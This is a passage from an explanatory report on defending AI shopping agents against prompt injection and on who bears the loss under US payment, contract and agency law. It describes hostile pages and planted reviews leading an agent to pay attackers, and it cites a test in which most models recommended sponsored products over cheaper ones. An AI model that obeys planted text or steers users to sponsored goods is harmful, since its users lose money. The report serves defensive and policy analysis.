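Some tasks also get their next step from outside text. "Do what my accountant asks in her email" is a reasonable request, but an agent can't carry it out if its planner never sees the email or its policy forbids acting on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent finds. They did in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of both banking and team chat tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked asked the agent to read a file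 and follow the instructions in it. FIDES applied its policy correctly, but the user's task was left undone.

Someone also has to write the policies. A company can pay a specialist to decide who may receive which documents, but a person with one mailbox is unlikely to do this herself. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies. Progent uses a language model to write them, and an attacker may try to influence that model. Policies also depend on correct labels, and nearly all these systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, even text she has pasted from someone else's email.

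These limitations are partly deliberate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper whose designs all work by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction may not matter for a narrow product, such as an agent that only sorts mail.

### Asking the user

When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, these systems usually ask the user. CaMeL can ask her before it writes to an unknown address, and Meta requires human approval when an agent has all three properties. The defence therefore depends partly on the user's attention, which is limited.

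It is not well established how often people approve such requests without reading them. Willison and Meta both warn that people do this but give no rate, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the effect of fatigue among the questions that still need research. Willison's evidence is an anecdote about Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from jet lag. The Forum adds that prompts people ignore or click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

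Asking the user to approve fewer actions might catch more harmful ones. Suppose clearing the inbox takes 60 actions, one of them harmful. If the agent asks about all 60 and the user reads one request in ten, she has a 10% chance of reading the harmful one. If it asks about only three and she reads nine in ten, the chance is 90%, provided that the harmful action is among the three. Even if the policy selects the harmful action only half the time, the chance is 45%. The gain depends on how much more carefully she reads when there are fewer requests, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. The agent should also act without asking only when she can undo the action.

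The content of an approval request matters as much as its frequency. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" contains no detail the user could object to. A better request would read: "Send your last three bank statements to this address? It comes from an email that arrived today, and you have never written to it before." The software can fill in these details from the tool call, the labels and the sent folder. The model shouldn't write the request, because it may repeat whatever has deceived it. AP2's trusted surface avoids this risk for payment mandates.

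Asking the user questions early can also help. If a task needs an important value that the user hasn't given, such as the account to pay, COBRA asks for it while making the plan, before the agent has read any outside content from the current task, so no web page can influence the wording of the question. This works better for paying a known landlord than for finding the cheapest kettle, where the user can't name the shop until the agent has found it.

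### Current guidance

In its brief of June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers combine fixed limits with classifiers, because strict limits alone may reduce usefulness too much. For riskier uses, it says developers could ban agents from combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It also recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and expects that people will increasingly review only consequential or doubtful steps while routine ones run unattended. The brief summarises what the Forum's member companies and other experts consider good practice, without setting requirements or reporting test results.

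One of its open questions is how to grant permissions only when a step needs them and revoke them straight afterwards. This would work for a one-time purchase like the kettle, but less well for a recurring job such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because the user would have to grant the same permission every morning or leave it in place.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, has older security frameworks that still apply to the computers and networks an agent runs on. The Forum points out that the best known, the 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, was not designed for what agents can now do. For agents themselves, OpenAI refers businesses to NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and to an analysis of the responses to NIST's request for views on agent security. Anthropic submitted its response in March 2026. The initiative and the analysis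 can guide developers, but neither gives buyers a standard to check a product against.

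## Who bears the loss when an agent is deceived

Technical limits reduce how much a deceived agent can lose, but they don't determine who pays. Suppose the user lives in the United States and has told her agent to buy an electric kettle for up to 40 dollars. The purchase could go wrong in three ways:

- The agent misreads an honest shop's listing and orders a stovetop kettle.
- A hostile page leads the agent to pay for something she didn't ask for, such as a gift card for the attacker.
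- A thief steals the card details she gave the agent and goes shopping himself.

In each case the charge first appears on the user's account. Whether she gets the money back depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

The federal rules that apply are Regulation E, which covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, and Regulation Z, which covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official commentary.

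The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that, under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The thief's purchases clearly qualify. In a CFPB example close to this case, a fraudster hacks a company and uses the account details a consumer had shared with it.

The statute published on GovInfo then caps the user's own loss from the theft at 50 dollars, although she may owe more if she reports the theft late. Carelessness doesn't raise the cap, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The cap is also 50 dollars for credit cards, but under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* she owes nothing if the thief ordered online with only the details printed on the card. The bank bears the rest, unless it can recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, the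 card networks' procedure for reversing a payment.

The mistaken order is much worse for her. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone her card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. Regulation Z has a nearly identical rule. Both use the example of a family member or co-worker, so a bank could argue that an agent is in the same position. Objecting that software isn't a person would hardly help the user, because if the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself and it was still authorised.

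The hostile page is the hardest case. If it tricks the agent into revealing the card number and the attacker then uses it, the theft rules probably apply, because the CFPB treats account details obtained by deception like stolen ones. If the page instead tricks the agent into making the payment, the attacker never has the card number, and the bank can argue that an authorised agent made a bad purchase. The user can reply that the attacker made the payment through her agent. She can compare this to a hacker taking over her phone and paying with its mobile wallet, which the CFPB counts as unauthorised.

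The better comparison may depend on the attack. When a forged entry makes an agent click "Buy Now" while it is trying to open a review, the attacker controls the agent roughly as a hacker controls a phone. Luring an agent with a false discount is closer to ordinary persuasion. The user's claim is also weaker if she received something of value, so an attacker who delivers a poor-quality kettle may be harder to challenge than one who delivers nothing.

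Regulation Z's wording gives her a better argument than Regulation E's. Regulation Z covers a person who obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which could describe someone who plants an instruction for an agent. But it also treats a payment as authorised if the person using the card had apparent authority, which means others could reasonably believe that person had permission. An honest marketplace that sold the gift card might rely on this, since the order came from the user's own agent.

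| What happened | Debit card | Credit card | Who probably pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong kettle | Probably authorised | Probably authorised | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| A hostile page leads the agent to pay | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the user has a better argument | The user, until the bank accepts her claim |
| A thief uses stolen card details | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | The bank or the shop, apart from the user's share of up to 50 dollars |

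No court or regulator appears to have applied these rules to AI agents. *AI in banking*, published by Backbase, which sells software to banks, says it is unresolved whether an agent counts as an authorised delegate in the way a person would. Kiplinger, a personal-finance publisher, quotes Aaron Painter of the security company Nametag as saying that banks already hold customers responsible for what their agents buy. That would be expected under these rules, but he gives no figures on actual disputes.

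### When the shop is at fault

Even if a payment was authorised, the user may have a complaint against the shop. If a fake shop takes 35 dollars and sends nothing, a user who paid by credit card can report the undelivered goods to the card issuer as a billing error. Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include undelivered goods, so a debit card user would depend on whatever protection her bank or card network offers.

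Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise other complaints against the issuer when a shop won't resolve them. This right generally applies only to purchases of more than 50 dollars, made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of her address. It also covers only claims she could make against the shop, so it doesn't help when an honest shop sent exactly what her agent ordered.

Painter gives the common advice to set up a separate bank account with a limited balance for the agent. This caps the loss but leaves the user with the weaker rights of a debit card. A credit card with a low limit would also cap the loss, and the user would keep the stronger rights. A user who stops trusting the agent should disconnect it and tell the bank, because the rule on exceeded permission makes her liable until the bank knows.

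### Whether the user is bound by the order

Payment rules determine whether the bank must refund the user, and contract law determines whether she owes the shop anything. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law.

The Act allows software to form contracts, and the version on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page lets two electronic agents do so even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person who uses it, on the principle that people are responsible for the results of their tools. Its official commentary gives the example of a computer that orders goods automatically when stocks run low. The order for the stovetop kettle would presumably be attributed to the user in the same way.

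The Act lets people cancel some mistaken orders, but the rule covers errors a person makes while dealing with someone else's machine. If the user typed "11" instead of "1" on a shop's automated order page, and the page gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel by promptly notifying the shop, returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. If her own agent ordered 11 kettles instead of one, the commentary would treat this as a system error, and she would have to rely on other rules.

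Under one of those rules, if both sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can cancel an order if the procedure would have caught the error. A signed mandate that specifies an electric kettle might count as such a procedure, so a shop that agreed to check the mandate but didn't could lose the sale. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies, and she would have a better case if the shop had reason to know the order was wrong.

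The Act's drafters had in mind software that follows preset rules, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to interpret the law accordingly. A court could therefore decide that a user isn't bound by an order that a hostile page put into her agent's context, though the Act doesn't require that result.

### What a human agent would owe her

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and estate agents. The person they act for is called the principal. As Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, explain, US law gives a human agent four main duties:

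- Loyalty: the agent must serve the principal's interests, not his own or a third party's.
- Disclosure: he must tell her the facts that matter to the task.
- Care: he must be as diligent and competent as people expect of someone in his position.
- Obedience: he must stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions.

A principal is generally bound by what her agent does within his authority, including his mistakes, but she can sue him if he breaches a duty to her. If the user sent a human buyer who ignored her instructions or took a bribe from the seller, she might have to pay the seller, but she could recover the loss and any secret profit from the buyer.

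A user is currently bound by her software agent's purchases much as she would be by a human buyer's, but she can't sue the agent when they go wrong. It has no money to pay damages and no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents are not legal entities, and propose ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company that is. They compare this to a licence plate, which connects a car to someone responsible for it.

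Cheong and colleagues argue that it is difficult to make the company behind the agent bear the loss instead, because several companies may shape an agent's behaviour, including those that train the model, host it and build the product around it. The user has no contract with most of them and can't easily show which one caused the error. Cheong and colleagues also think that the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs doesn't fit AI agents well.

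Some losses are easier to trace to a company's choices. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human buyer who did this without telling his principal would breach his duty of loyalty. When software does it on a company's instructions, that company is the natural defendant. A loss caused by a planted review is harder to assign, because the main wrongdoer is an outsider who may be impossible to find.

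### The American Express offer

In April 2026, American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the first commitment of its kind in the industry. Kiplinger describes the company as the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. However, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* promises the protection only "in the future", and ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) still quoted that wording in October.

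The protection depends on a record of what the customer wanted. On 13 October, American Express published a framework for creating this record, called Intent Intelligence. The agent's software records the conditions of the purchase, such as the shop and the maximum price, and the customer approves them. The system then issues an identifier and a token. The agent uses the token to obtain a substitute for the card number. American Express can then compare the purchase with what the customer approved.

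American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that the framework had no live integrations, as etailment's *American Express* (2026) also reports. Inc. Russia gives an example from Hannah Bozian, an American Express vice-president: if a customer asks for white Nike trainers and the agent picks Adidas, the company could stop the payment before it goes through.

According to the published terms, the protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges when a purchase differs from the approved request. The main conditions are:

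- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and send it the approved request.
- The customer must first try to return the item, where possible.
- A claim may fail if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" product.

The stovetop kettle would probably qualify if the approved request specified an electric one. If the user had asked only for "a really nice kettle", she might get nothing. American Express also reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

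The thief's purchases would fall under the ordinary fraud rules. *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026) reports that the company would also treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud rather than error. It is unclear whether an agent deceived by a false review counts as compromised. If it doesn't, the user may have no claim under the new protection, because the kettle from the dishonest shop could match her request exactly. The most successful shopping attacks promote something close to what the user wanted, so they could often leave her in this position.

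Shops would benefit too. At present a shop can fill an order correctly and still face a complaint that the agent misunderstood its user. American Express told Mușat it would protect shops from chargebacks when the agent made the error in a properly authenticated purchase. The company would presumably bear the cost or recover it from the agent's developer. It also said it was adding to the existing liability rules, not replacing them.

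The cost of such a promise is hard to predict. American Express has not seen an increase in disputes over agent purchases, according to Inc. Russia, but this may only mean that agents have made few purchases to dispute. Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited when the company announced the protection.

### Where liability would improve security

Lawmakers could place more of these losses on the model developer, on the deployer that builds the product around the model, or on the user. Whichever party bears more of the losses would have more reason to prevent them.

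The argument for making the deployer bear the loss is that it can prevent many losses cheaply. It chooses the agent's tools, its spending controls and when it asks the user to confirm. Suppose errors and attacks cost users an average of 10 cents per purchase, and an extra check costing 2 cents per purchase would halve this. A deployer that had to refund its users would save 5 cents by spending 2. If users bore the loss, the deployer would gain nothing from the check unless it attracted more customers. Users can rarely tell which agents are safer, so competition may put little pressure on deployers to add such checks.

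The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already uses an incentive like this. According to its commentary, letting people cancel mistaken orders gives businesses that run automated systems a reason to add a confirmation screen. But liability could also make deployers so cautious that they constantly interrupt the user or refuse unfamiliar shops, and they might raise their prices. Some agents have no commercial deployer. A user who installs open-source software on her own computer is in effect her own deployer, and the volunteers who wrote it probably could not afford to refund everyone's purchases.

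Only model developers can train a model to resist planted text, and an improvement to one model can protect the users of many products. Developers would have less reason to make such improvements if they never paid for losses. However, a developer can't control every product that uses its model, and the same model can be easier to attack in one agent than in another. If developers were liable for every loss, they would pay for some deployers' poor designs, and those deployers would have less reason to fix them.

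The argument for leaving losses with the user is that she chooses the agent, writes the request and decides how much access to give it. If she could always get a refund, she might grant unlimited access, ignore warnings or falsely blame the agent for a purchase she regretted. But she can't inspect the model, and a vague approval request may not show her what she is buying. The law on stolen cards accepts some carelessness by consumers so that banks have a strong reason to detect fraud. A similar compromise for agents would have the user bear a small fixed share of each loss and the companies bear the rest.

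Any of these rules would also need to assign the burden of proof. The deployer usually has the records of what the agent read and did, while the user may have only a bank statement. A user who had to prove that a hostile page caused the purchase would often lose even when it was true. For credit cards, the statute on GovInfo makes the issuer prove that the conditions for charging the cardholder have been met. A similar rule for agents would give deployers a reason to keep good records, since a deployer without them would have to pay.
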